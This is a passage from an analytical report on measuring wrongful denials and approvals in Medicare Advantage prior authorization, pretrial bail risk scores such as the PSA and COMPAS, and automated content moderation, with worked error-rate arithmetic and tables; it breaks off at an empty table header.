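The overturn rate of about four in five covers only the denials that people appealed, so it doesn't show what share of all denials were wrong. Suppose an insurer denies 100 requests, people appeal 10, and the insurer overturns 8. The share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 8%, if none of the 90 unappealed denials was wrong, to 98%, if all of them were.

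More generally, let A be the share of denials that people appeal and V the share of those appeals that succeed. If appeals always reach the right answer, the share of denials that are wrong lies between

A × V and 1 − A × (1 − V).

The two limits are 1 − A apart. This gap depends only on how many people appeal, so a higher overturn rate raises both limits without narrowing the range.

The table applies this to all Medicare Advantage requests in 2024 and to three kinds of care after a hospital stay. The figures for care after a hospital stay come from two reports by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services, which KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) summarizes.

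| Type of request | Denied | Denials appealed | Appeals overturned | Possible share of denials that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% to 98% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% to 77% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% to 82% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |

Ranking services by overturn rate could easily mislead someone looking for the most wrongful denials. Skilled nursing facilities have by far the highest overturn rate, but insurers deny so many requests for long-term care hospitals that overturned denials make up at least 8% of all those requests, compared with 2% for skilled nursing facilities.

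Of all 4.1 million denials, between about 380,000 and about 4 million were wrongful. If every approval was correct, the wrongful-denial rate was between 0.8% and 7.6%.

The true share of wrong denials is probably well below 80.7%, because people with strong cases have more reason to appeal. But that isn't certain, since the people with the strongest cases may be the least able to appeal, as seems likely in Idaho.

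Appeals can also reach the wrong answer, so the true figure may fall outside even these wide ranges. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied later. Whether such a denial was wrongful depends on whether one judges by the patient's condition or by the file the insurer had. An insurer may also reverse a denial that was right. If it upholds a denial on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's public star rating. When few people appeal, granting their appeals may be cheaper than contesting them.

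Denial rates have a similar problem. UnitedHealth and Humana each issued about 13 denials per 100 members in 2024, but UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests and Humana only 5.8%. The rates differ because Humana decided 2.2 requests per member, compared with 1.0 at UnitedHealth. Humana may require prior authorization for more services that it almost always approves, which would make it look less strict.

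Newer figures are less useful because they don't include the share of denials that people appealed, which is needed to calculate the range. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that in 2025 the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied an average of 12% of standard requests and overturned 67% of appealed denials. The rule behind these disclosures requires insurers to report percentages but not counts, and it doesn't require them to report the share appealed.

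### What a random re-review adds

Reviewers can get a much better estimate by deciding a random sample of denials again, whether or not anyone appealed. HHS OIG (2022), the inspector general's office, did this with 250 prior authorization denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts read every case file, and physicians examined the medical records in some of them. AHA (2022), the American Hospital Association, reported that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules.

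In 2019 people appealed 7.5% of denials and won more than 80% of those appeals. From these figures alone, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere between about 6% and 99%. The inspector general's review of a few hundred case files was far more informative. With a simple random sample of 250, the margin of error around 13% would be about four percentage points either way, though the inspector general's sample was stratified, so its margin differs somewhat.

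Insurers overturned at least 6 of every 100 denials that year, while about 13 of every 100 were wrong. Together, the two sources suggest that appeals left around half of the wrongful denials in place, even if every reversal corrected one. When appeals miss that many, they justify only a slightly stricter approval threshold, as the home-care calculation showed.

The 13% figure is seven years old and covers all services together, so it can't show whether most nursing-facility denials are wrong. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) uses denial and appeal data from June 2024. The inspector general plans to review a sample of case files next. One Medicare Advantage advocacy group has objected that the 2024 data are outdated, according to MedCity News (2026). CMS neither accepted nor rejected the inspector general's recommendation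 to regularly collect data by service and contractor, but it is testing more detailed reporting and expects to require it from 2027.

The same method would work for WISeR. Reviewing a random sample of 400 Virtix denials would estimate the share that were wrong to within about five percentage points.

### Why appeals never reveal wrongful approvals

Medicare Advantage insurers approved 48.7 million requests in full in 2024. Because nobody appeals an approval, appeal figures don't show how many of those requests were for patients who didn't qualify. An agency that judged its reviewers by appeals alone could eliminate overturned denials by approving every request.

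Finding wrongful approvals requires someone to check approved cases. Medicare's contractors have long audited some claims after paying them. In WISeR, CMS audits the companies' decisions against the coverage rules. Doctors can earn an exemption from review if they have made at least 10 requests and had 90% or more approved. The companies must also recheck these exempt doctors and can ask each one for up to 10 patient records a year. Medicare takes back the payment for any treatment that was not medically necessary.

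Checking 10 claims can identify a doctor who usually bills improperly, but will often miss one who does so occasionally. If 5% of an exempt doctor's claims are improper, a random check of 10 will find none of them 60% of the time. CMS could pool the checks across all exempt doctors to better estimate their overall rate of improper claims, then publish that rate next to the share of denials that its auditors found wrong.

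### The claim that nH Predict is wrong 90% of the time

In November 2023 the families of two Medicare Advantage patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota over nH Predict, a tool made by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. The tool compares a patient with six million others in a database and predicts how many days of care the patient will need after leaving the hospital. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used these predictions to stop paying for care, and that the tool had a 90% error rate.

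Payerchin explains in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* that the figure comes from appeals, which patients won more than 90% of the time. According to the complaint, about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, patients would have appealed 20 of every 10,000 denials and won 18. The other 9,980 were not appealed, so the number of wrongful denials could be anywhere from 18 to 9,998, and the tool could be very good or terrible.

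The lead plaintiff's case shows another weakness in using appeals to measure wrongful denials. Gene Lokken, who was 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his nursing facility after about 19 days, and he lost several appeals. His family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month for almost a year until he died. If appeal results decided whether a denial was correct, his would count as correct, which the lawsuit disputes. The other patient, Dale Tetzloff, had a stroke. His wife won an appeal, but the company cut off payment again after 40 days.

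UnitedHealth denies the allegations. It says the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that staff base coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the plan's terms. But Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, cites internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days, and employees who missed the target risked discipline.

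A target like that could produce many wrongful denials even if the predictions were excellent. Suppose the tool correctly predicts the median stay for each type of patient. Half the patients of each type need longer, so an insurer that stopped paying on the predicted day would cut them off too early. Choosing that cutoff means treating a wrongful denial and a wrongful approval as equally bad. If a wrongful denial is four times as bad, the insurer should keep paying until only 20% of similar patients would still need care.

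The inspector general's 2026 findings give some independent reason for concern about naviHealth. The company handled half of all Medicare Advantage requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that did their own reviews and 9% for other contractors, the AHA reports. Insurers overturned 97% of naviHealth's denials that people appealed. These figures can't confirm the 90% claim, because they cover admissions and the lawsuit is about payments that stopped partway through a stay. The 97% figure also has the same limits as any other overturn rate.

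The case was ongoing as of late September 2026. It had survived a major challenge, and UnitedHealth had to hand over internal information. The company's records may show how often denials that nobody appealed were wrong, if the company ever checked. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar class action.

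## Bail decisions, where wrongful detention cannot be observed

The inspector general could estimate how many Medicare Advantage denials were wrong because reviewers could decide the requests again from the files, but nobody can do that for bail. After an arrest, a judge in the United States decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail, based largely on whether the judge expects the person to return to court and stay out of trouble. A wrongful approval occurs when the judge releases someone who then disappears or commits a crime, and court records will often show it. Jailing someone who would have returned without offending is a wrongful denial, but no file can show what the person would have done if released.

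### How a pretrial risk score works

The Intercept (2020) reported that in 2011 Kentucky became one of the first states to require judges to consult a risk score before trial, as part of reforms meant to reduce incarceration and its cost. Similar scores spread as other places gave up cash bail, which keeps people in jail for being poor, and needed another way to decide whom to hold.

One of the best-known bail risk tools is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). It uses nine factors covering the defendant's age and criminal history, and leaves out race and gender. It gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. Courts can use a fixed formula to turn these scores into a recommendation. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, notes that most such tools rely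 on older statistical methods instead of machine learning. The PSA's weights appear to come from a standard regression, rounded to whole numbers to make scoring easier.

Pretrial risk scores predict moderately well. When a defendant who went on to offend or miss court is compared with one who did not, both chosen at random, the first has the higher score between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Someone must still choose the score above which a defendant stays in jail. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this a question of values, and suggest that strict and lenient judges disagree partly about which error they would rather make.

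### The 300 people whose behavior nobody sees

Suppose a court handles 1,000 defendants, releases 700 and detains 300. Of those released, 105 offend before trial. The court made 105 wrongful releases, but it could have made anywhere from 0 to 300 wrongful detentions.

| | If all 300 would have offended | If none of the 300 would have offended |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful detentions | 0 | 300 |
| Wrongful-denial rate | 0% | 33.5% (300 of 895) |
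| Wrongful-approval rate | 25.9% (105 of 405) | 100% (105 of 105) |
| Accuracy | 89.5% | 59.5% |

The wrongful-approval rate is uncertain too. The court knows about every wrongful release, but it doesn't know the total number of defendants who would have offended if released, because some of them may be in jail.

Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because the decisions determine which outcomes can be observed. A simple fix is to assume that detained defendants would have offended at the same 15% rate as released ones, which would make 255 of the 300 detentions wrongful. But the judge presumably had a reason to detain them, perhaps one that appears in no database, such as a threat made in the courtroom. If they were twice as risky as the released defendants, 210 detentions were wrongful.

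The gap also affects politics. Moore, Ferguson and Guerin (2023), in *How accurate are rebuttable presumptions of pretrial dangerousness?*, point out that newspapers name the defendant who commits a terrible crime after release, while people detained needlessly are "largely invisible". When their study questioned plans to detain more people, a spokesperson for New Mexico's governor replied that it mentioned nearly 100 defendants charged with new violent felonies while on release. That was a fair point about real victims, but nobody could give a comparable count of people jailed needlessly.

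### Partial ways around the problem

Where courts assign cases to judges at random, a lenient judge's results can narrow the estimate of how many people a strict judge wrongly detained. Suppose the court above has a strict judge, and a lenient colleague gets 1,000 similar defendants and releases 900, of whom 165 offend and 735 do not. Between 0 and 100 of the 100 people the lenient judge detained would also not have offended, so each judge's caseload contained between 735 and 835 people who would not have offended. The strict judge released only 595 such people, and therefore wrongly detained between 140 and 240, a narrower range than 0 to 300.

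A 2018 study led by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg used differences in leniency this way to compare New York City judges with a machine-learning model. In simulations, the model could have cut crime (mostly failures to appear) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. The model was custom-built and used much more information than the PSA's nine factors.

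Rambachan (2021), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, reanalyzed New York bail decisions under weaker assumptions about what judges want and know, and found that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes about who would fail to appear. Letting an algorithm take over only the decisions where those mistakes occurred never made outcomes worse and improved the worst-case result by up to 20%. The effect of replacing the judges entirely was less clear. It could make the worst-case result up to 25% worse, depending on how heavily one weighs detention against missed court dates.

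Moore and colleagues asked a narrower question that they could answer without data on detained defendants. Lawmakers had proposed rules that would presume certain defendants dangerous, such as everyone charged with a violent felony, and require the defense to argue for release. The researchers took more than 15,000 felony defendants whom judges in the Albuquerque area had released, identified those each rule would have detained, and checked what those defendants did after release.

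Depending on the rule, 71% to 90% of the people it would have jailed faced no new charge before trial, and at most 5% faced a new violent felony charge. The broadest rules would have jailed 20 or more people to prevent one violent felony. Among released defendants with the Public Safety Assessment's highest risk score and its violence flag, 7% faced a new violent felony charge and 71% faced no new charge.

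In this report's terms, the 71% to 90% is the share of additional denials that would be wrong, though Moore and colleagues call it a false-positive rate. It covers only people whom judges had released, so it can't measure how many of those already in jail were there needlessly. New charges are also an imperfect measure of crime, since police miss many offenses and some charges are false.

### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

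In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which a judge would see the PSA risk score. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2025) analyzes 1,891 first arrests from this trial. In each case, the judge either released the person on a signed promise or demanded cash bail. Because the cases were chosen at random, similar judges decided similar cases with and without the score.

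To compare them, the researchers define the average harm per case as

R = (share wrongly released) + w × (share wrongly given cash bail),

where w is the cost ratio, the number of wrongful releases considered as bad as one needless cash bail. Instead of choosing a value for w, the researchers asked which values would favor each way of deciding.

Neither group's needless cash bails are countable, for the reason already given. But the difference between the groups is. Randomization makes the two groups alike, apart from chance, so each contains the same share of people who would behave if released. Every such person either gets released or gets cash bail needlessly. If the judge releases more of them with the score, needless cash bails must fall by exactly as much:

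change in needless cash bail = −(change in correct releases).

Say each group has 1,000 cases. Without the score, the judge releases 600 people who behave and 150 who offend. With it, the figures are 610 and 140. The score has then prevented 10 wrongful releases and 10 needless cash bails, although nobody knows whether the total of needless cash bails fell from 100 to 90 or from 200 to 190. (The *PNAS* version prints this relationship once with the sign reversed, but its main theorem has it right.)

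The method assumes that the score can affect defendants only through the judge's decision, and that showing the judge the score in one case doesn't change the judge's decisions in others. The researchers used only first arrests, partly to make the second assumption more plausible.

### The results for each kind of error

Giving the judge the score made no significant difference to needless cash bail or to releases that ended in a new crime. Counts in an earlier version of the paper, posted by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) under the same title, show that the judge demanded cash bail in 25% of cases without the score and 26% with it. Agreement with the score's recommendation rose from 70% to 76%, so the judge was not simply ignoring it.

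The trial had no group in which the score alone determined the decision, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how well it would have done. As a rough illustration, in the 943 cases that the judge decided without seeing the score, the judge's decision differed from the score's 284 times.

In 195 of those cases, the score called for cash bail but the judge chose release, so the records show how those people behaved. If a quarter of them offended, as in the trial as a whole, following the score would have prevented 49 wrongful releases and added 146 needless cash bails. In the other 89 cases, the judge demanded cash bail but the score called for release, so it is unknown how those people would have behaved if released.

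| Effect of following the score instead of the judge | If none of the 89 would have offended | If all 89 would have offended |
|---|---|---|
| Needless cash bails | 57 more | 146 more |
| Wrongful releases | 49 fewer | 40 more |

Needless cash bail increases under any assumption about the missing outcomes, while wrongful releases could rise or fall. The same pattern appeared in the full analysis, which also accounts for chance and for differences between cases. Using the score alone produced substantially more needless cash bail, and its effect on wrongful releases was not statistically significant.

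The researchers' summary that the score is "less accurate" than the judge is therefore a little too simple. For new crimes, the judge alone clearly does better only if one needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as one wrongful release. If the two errors are weighted equally, it is unclear which does better, although the score's overall error rate was significantly higher for non-white defendants. The researchers tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the score alone was clearly better.

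They also gave Llama 3, an open-weight language model, the same facts the PSA uses. It too recommended unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge imposed it, with no clear reduction in wrongful releases. Far stronger models now exist, but any model limited to those few facts would lack whatever else the judge learned in court.

The trial measures needless demands for cash bail, and the number of needless detentions could be quite different. Some people pay the bail and go home, while others are given a signature bond but stay in jail because immigration officials or another court want them held. The results are also interim, covering about 40% of enrolled cases, and come from one county.

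### What other studies found about judges

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They describe the Dane County trial as the first of its kind in a real court. The other evidence is weaker but slightly more favorable. A pooled analysis of 22 observational studies found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

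The review found little sign that judges defer to a computer, which critics often worry about. Calo and Citron gave the same warning about benefits officials. In Virginia, where judges received a score at sentencing, the score's influence shrank over time.

Overruling a score can improve a bail decision or make it worse. A study of 62 judges found that some made better decisions than the algorithm recommended. Those judges were less likely to release people whose violent charges involved an adult victim or whose cases had other aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which barely predicted misconduct. The sample is small, but the results suggest that a court could learn more from studying its judges' overrides than from telling them all to follow the score or all to ignore it.

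### COMPAS and the two meanings of equal treatment

The best-known dispute over error rates in criminal justice concerned COMPAS. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have been labeled high-risk, which is a false positive (recounted in Narayanan, 2025, *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*). Among defendants who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely to have been labeled low-risk. Overall accuracy was similar for the two groups, so reporting only accuracy by race would not have shown this disparity.

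Defenders of COMPAS answered that its scores were calibrated for both groups, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. Both sides could be right. In an invented example with two groups of 1,000 people, a score labels each person high-risk or low-risk, and in both groups 70% of those labeled high-risk and 30% of those labeled low-risk reoffend.

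| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Labeled high-risk | 500, of whom 350 reoffend | 250, of whom 175 reoffend |
| Labeled low-risk | 500, of whom 150 reoffend | 750, of whom 225 reoffend |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Wrongful-denial rate, if high-risk means jail | 30% (150 of 500) | 12.5% (75 of 600) |
| Wrongful-approval rate | 30% (150 of 500) | 56% (225 of 400) |

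The label has the same meaning and accuracy in both groups. But among people who would have stayed out of trouble, those in group 1 are more than twice as likely to go to jail as those in the other group.

This follows from the arithmetic of the rates. Let b be the share of a group that would reoffend, v the share of high-risk labels that are correct, and m the wrongful-approval rate. Correct high-risk labels make up b × (1 − m) of the group, and there are (1 − v)/v wrong labels for each correct one. Dividing the wrong labels by the share of people who would not reoffend gives

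wrongful-denial rate = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − v) / v] × (1 − m).

If two groups have the same predictive value (v) and the same miss rate (m) but different base rates (b), their wrongful-denial rates must differ, except in extreme cases such as a score that never wrongly labels anyone high-risk. A court could equalize the error rates by using a different cutoff for each group, but it would jail some people and release others with the same estimated risk.

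The result takes b as given, but estimates of b are doubtful. Studies usually measure reoffending by new arrests or convictions, which depend partly on where police look for crime. If police arrest people in one group more readily for the same conduct, the score can be calibrated to arrests and still overstate how much crime that group commits.

Narayanan, a computer scientist who helped write a textbook on algorithmic fairness, now thinks this debate asked the wrong question. Even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity, he argues, it would still be unclear whether the state should jail people for crimes they have not committed, or whether defendants had a fair chance to challenge their scores. He calls treating fairness as a statistical property of an algorithm "effectively a category error", because what happens to people depends on the whole institution. After risk scores arrived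 in Kentucky, judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas, so white defendants benefited more, even though the score was no more racially biased than the judges' own discretion.

Evidence from Dane County supports part of this argument. The score's own errors leaned toward needless cash bail, but giving the score to the judge did not noticeably change either type of error, so publishing only the score's error profile would have misled people about the court. This is a good reason to measure the errors in the court's final decisions as well, but only a weak reason to stop measuring errors, which Narayanan does not propose. He and his coauthors have described equal error rates as a meaningful diagnostic that should not become a constraint for developers to satisfy.

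### Whether ten guilty to one innocent applies to bail

English and American lawyers have an old answer to how these errors should be weighed. The 18th-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the approval threshold is 1/11, so a court should acquit anyone with more than about a 9% chance of being innocent.

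Not everyone accepts the Blackstone principle, even for trials. Epps (2015) argues in *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* that it worsens a political failure in criminal justice, and that the resulting harm to defendants and everyone else could outweigh the benefits. Joel Johnson replied in *Benefits of Error in Criminal Justice* that these effects are doubtful and that the principle protects innocent defendants by promoting equality. In his rejoinder, *One Last Word on the Blackstone Principle*, Epps acknowledges Johnson's point that many of the pressures on police, prosecutors and voters would exist without the principle. According to Findley (2018) in *Reducing Error in the Criminal Justice System*, the philosopher Larry Laudan thinks the system should minimize total harm, including harm from criminals it fails to convict. The public may be closer to Laudan than to Blackstone,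 since Criminal Legal News' *Aversion to Error* reports that Americans rate wrongful acquittals and wrongful convictions as equally bad.

The case for applying the ratio to bail is that people detained before trial are legally innocent, and a month in a cell is much the same whether or not the state calls it punishment. Detained people can also lose their jobs and homes and feel pushed to plead guilty. But bail decisions depend on predicting what someone will do, which is rarely possible with near-certainty, whereas evidence at trial can sometimes prove almost beyond dispute that someone committed a particular crime. The US Supreme Court treats pretrial detention as regulation instead of punishment, and in 1987 it upheld a federal law allowing detention when there is "clear and convincing evidence" of danger.

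If a wrongful detention is 10 times as bad as a wrongful release, courts would detain almost nobody on the basis of a risk score, because detention would require at least a 91% chance of a new charge. In the highest-risk group that Moore and colleagues studied, 29% faced any new charge. Jailing that whole group would make sense only if a wrongful release were at least 2.4 times as bad as a wrongful detention (71 divided by 29), the opposite of Blackstone's preference. If only violent felonies justify detention, a wrongful release would have to be about 13 times as bad (93 divided by 7).

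In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson tried to measure the ratio instead of adopting an existing one. They asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. The median respondent considered a day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. Answers were similar across race, gender and class, and among people who had been in jail or victims of crime.

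These answers support a stricter rule than the usual formula. The loss function in the Wisconsin trial assigns no loss to a correct detention, but jail harms people even if they would have offended. Let J be the harm of the detention, H the harm of the crime, and p the chance that the person would commit it. Detention prevents more harm than it causes only if p × H > J, or p > J/H. If a month in jail is as bad as an assault, J/H is 1, and no chance of an assault can justify the month. In one study of COMPAS, 2.5% of the highest-risk group were rearrested for a violent offense within a month, so a court would have to jail 40 such people for a month to prevent one such offense.

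Survey answers about imagined jail terms are a rough guide, and some people will think an arrested person's welfare should count for less than a victim's. Stevenson and Mayson suspect that courts already reason this way, and argue that it conflicts with the presumption of innocence. Rearrests also undercount violence, but if police caught only half of the offenders, a court would still have to jail 20 people to prevent one offense, so the conclusion holds despite fairly large errors in the data. Stevenson and Mayson left out people likely to flee, so the conclusion doesn't cover them.

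A defendant can ask a court to correct a mistake in their criminal record, but can't prove on appeal what they would have done if released. Upturn, a group that works on technology and justice, proposed a default that suits this problem in its *Comments to California Judicial Council on S.B. 10 and Pretrial Risk Information*. It argued that if courts use risk scores at all, they should use them to identify people to release immediately or to offer services, and never to justify detention. A judge who wanted to hold someone would then need evidence about that person. Judges could still make mistakes and detain people needlessly, but they could not impose extra cash bail based on the score alone, as the score recommended in Dane County.

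## Content moderation, where removal and inaction both harm someone

When an online platform wrongly leaves up a threat, the person it targets may already have read it and can ask the platform to take it down. By contrast, when a judge wrongly releases a defendant, the future victim is usually unknown and has no say in the decision. Software makes many moderation decisions alone. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to the trade publication Social Media Today, which summarized TikTok's latest report under EU law.

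Removing a permitted post is a wrongful denial, which harms the speaker. Leaving up a forbidden post is a wrongful approval, which harms the person it attacks, or the public if the post is, for example, a scam. The speaker can appeal once the post disappears, but the target has to find the post, report it and, if the platform does nothing, complain again. Someone defamed in a private group may never learn of it, and people who believe in a false cure don't know they have anything to report.

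### How a 98.9% accurate filter gets most removals wrong

Suppose users publish 1,000,000 posts, of which 1% break the rules. A filter misses 10% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Breaks the rules | Follows the rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 9,000 | 9,900 | 18,900 |
| Left up | 1,000 | 980,100 | 981,100 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

The filter is 98.9% accurate, but 9,900 of its 18,900 removals (52%) are wrong. Switching it off would raise accuracy to 99%, because the platform would make 10,000 mistakes instead of 10,900.

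Let b be the share of posts that break the rules, m the share of those that the filter misses, and f the share of permitted posts that it wrongly flags. Then

share of removals that are wrong = f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + (1 − m)b].

The same filter would be wrong in only 9% of its removals if 10% of posts broke the rules, but in 92% if only 0.1% did. A filter that works well against spam can therefore do badly against rarer violations, even if its two error rates stay the same. If 1% of posts broke the rules, the filter could wrongly flag only about one in 1,000 permitted posts to bring the share of wrong removals down to 10% without missing more violations.

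### Meta's decision to remove less

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said that the company's filters were removing too much permitted content. Tech Policy Press' *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations* records Meta's plan to focus the filters on illegal content and severe violations, and to act on lesser violations only after someone reported them. Meta would also "require much higher confidence before taking down content".

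A platform that requires 80% confidence before removing a post treats a wrongful removal as 4 times as bad as a missed violation, and one that requires 95% treats it as 19 times as bad.

EFF welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging made mistakes, and pointed to reports that some of those mistakes had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content. In *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, was concerned with harmful content being left up. It warned that Meta could stop enforcing its rules in 97% of key areas, including hate speech and incitement to violence. The group analyzed the announced policies and did not measure their effects.

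Meta has since published figures on both removal and inaction in its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). These figures include precision, the share of removals that are correct, and prevalence, the estimated share of content views that go to content breaking a given rule.

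| Quarter | Wrongful removals | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | US mistakes down more than 75% since the change | Rose |
| Q3 2025 | Precision above 90% on Facebook, above 87% on Instagram | 0.19–0.20% |
| Q4 2025 | Steady, except that a bug briefly more than doubled false positives | 0.15–0.16% |
| Q2 2026 | Precision about 91% on Facebook, 92% on Instagram | 0.20–0.21% |

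The clearest sign of a trade-off came in the second quarter of 2025, when Meta itself attributed a rise in violent content to its changes to reduce mistakes. It took further steps to bring the figure down. Meta attributes a later rise in 2026 to real-world events. Prevalence stayed roughly level in most other areas, so the figures don't support the most alarming predictions.

It is harder to tell how much speakers gained, because Meta published no precision figure from before the change, and a 75% fall in mistakes could come from better filters or from fewer removals. A platform that went from 100 removals with 20 mistakes to 25 removals with 5 would cut its mistakes by 75%, but its precision would stay at 80% and it would leave up 60 more posts that break the rules. Meta also relaxed some of its rules in January 2025, and a post that no longer breaks a rule can't count as a miss.

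Meta estimates precision by having reviewers check samples of removed content against its policies, as Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains. This is better than counting successful appeals. But Meta reports one average for each platform, which could hide large differences between rules. If 90% of removals were spam and 95% of those were correct, an overall precision of 91% would mean that only 55% of the other removals were correct.

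Prevalence depends on how much forbidden content people post and how many others see it, as well as on how much moderation misses, so it can't be read as a miss rate. Hundreds of abusive comments about one woman could ruin her week without changing the prevalence figure at the second decimal place.

False positives affect many people. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, reports that Meta counted more than 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. Meta emphasized that this was less than 0.1% of everything posted.

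A better system can reduce both wrongful removals and missed violations, whereas adjusting an existing system's threshold reduces one by increasing the other. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, newer AI found more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did and made over 60% fewer mistakes.

### What EU law makes platforms publish

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* provides a standard template that requires them to report accuracy, precision and recall (the share of violations that the system catches).

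The template therefore separates the two directions of error. Subtracting precision from 1 gives the share of removals that are wrong, and subtracting recall from 1 gives the wrongful-approval rate. The template doesn't require the wrongful-denial rate, which is the chance that a speaker's permitted post is removed. That rate appears only among the examples that platforms may describe in a text field. Platforms must also give some measure of exposure, such as the share of views that went to forbidden content.

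The first reports on this template cover the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects them for the eight largest social networks in the EU. The table restates the figures for six of these networks as errors. The last column is calculated from the other three, as explained below.

| Platform | Accuracy | Removals that are wrong | Violations missed | Implied share of posts that break the rules |
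|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 4% | 48% | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 3% | 27% | Under 2% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 13.7% | 99.85% | 1.1% |
| X | 98.8% | 0.2% | 1.4% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 2.4% | 6.2% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 6% | 5% | Impossible |

YouTube's accuracy is the same as that of the imaginary filter above, but its systems missed nearly all violations, while the filter missed 10%. The company may have counted only removals that involved no human, in which case its reviewers could have caught many of the rest. Facebook missed almost half of violations, yet its accuracy rounds to 100% because violations are so rare among all posts.

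To get the last column, let A be accuracy, P precision and R recall. For every post that breaks the rules, a system makes on average 1 − R misses and R(1 − P)/P wrongful removals. Together these must add up to the overall error rate, 1 − A, so the share of posts that break the rules is

b = (1 − A) / [(1 − R) + R(1 − P)/P].

This works only if a platform calculated all three numbers from the same posts. Facebook and YouTube seem to have used roughly everything users posted. X and TikTok seem to have used posts that mostly broke the rules, perhaps ones a filter had already flagged. Snapchat can't have calculated all three numbers from the same posts, because with its precision and recall, accuracy could not fall much below 89%. It may have averaged across several systems. Readers can't conclude from the accuracy column that YouTube moderates better than TikTok.

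In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, Meta researchers Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) trace this problem to the law, which never defines accuracy. They note that a platform could define accuracy as the share of decisions that nobody successfully appealed, and then improve its score by granting fewer appeals. TikTok's reported accuracy fell when it began using the new template. TikTok (2025) announced an "accuracy rate" of 99.2% for the first half of 2025. For the next six months, on the new template, it reported an accuracy of 91.8% and a precision of 97.6%. The drop seems more likely to reflect a change in what TikTok was measuring than a sudden collapse in its filters.

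The European Commission says in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) that the template makes it easy to compare how many decisions platforms take in each area. Trujillo and colleagues are less satisfied. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative under its rules, but only 170,000 such actions appear in the EU's database of individual decisions. Separate error figures for each language matter because a filter that works in English may miss a great deal in Slovak. The law requires the largest platforms to give these figures for all 24 official EU languages, but only Facebook and Instagram did.

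### Three classifiers with similar scores

Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Hate*, tested how the labels used in training affect the two errors. They took 2,030 memes from a standard research collection in which each meme is labeled hateful or neutral. Three annotators relabeled them separately for incivility, meaning a rude tone, and intolerance, meaning content that attacks groups or threatens pluralism. About half the memes had neither quality. The researchers trained two small open models, LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL, and compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which they used without further training.

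| Model | Accuracy on hatefulness | Hateful memes missed | Neutral memes wrongly flagged | Intolerant memes missed | Tolerant memes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
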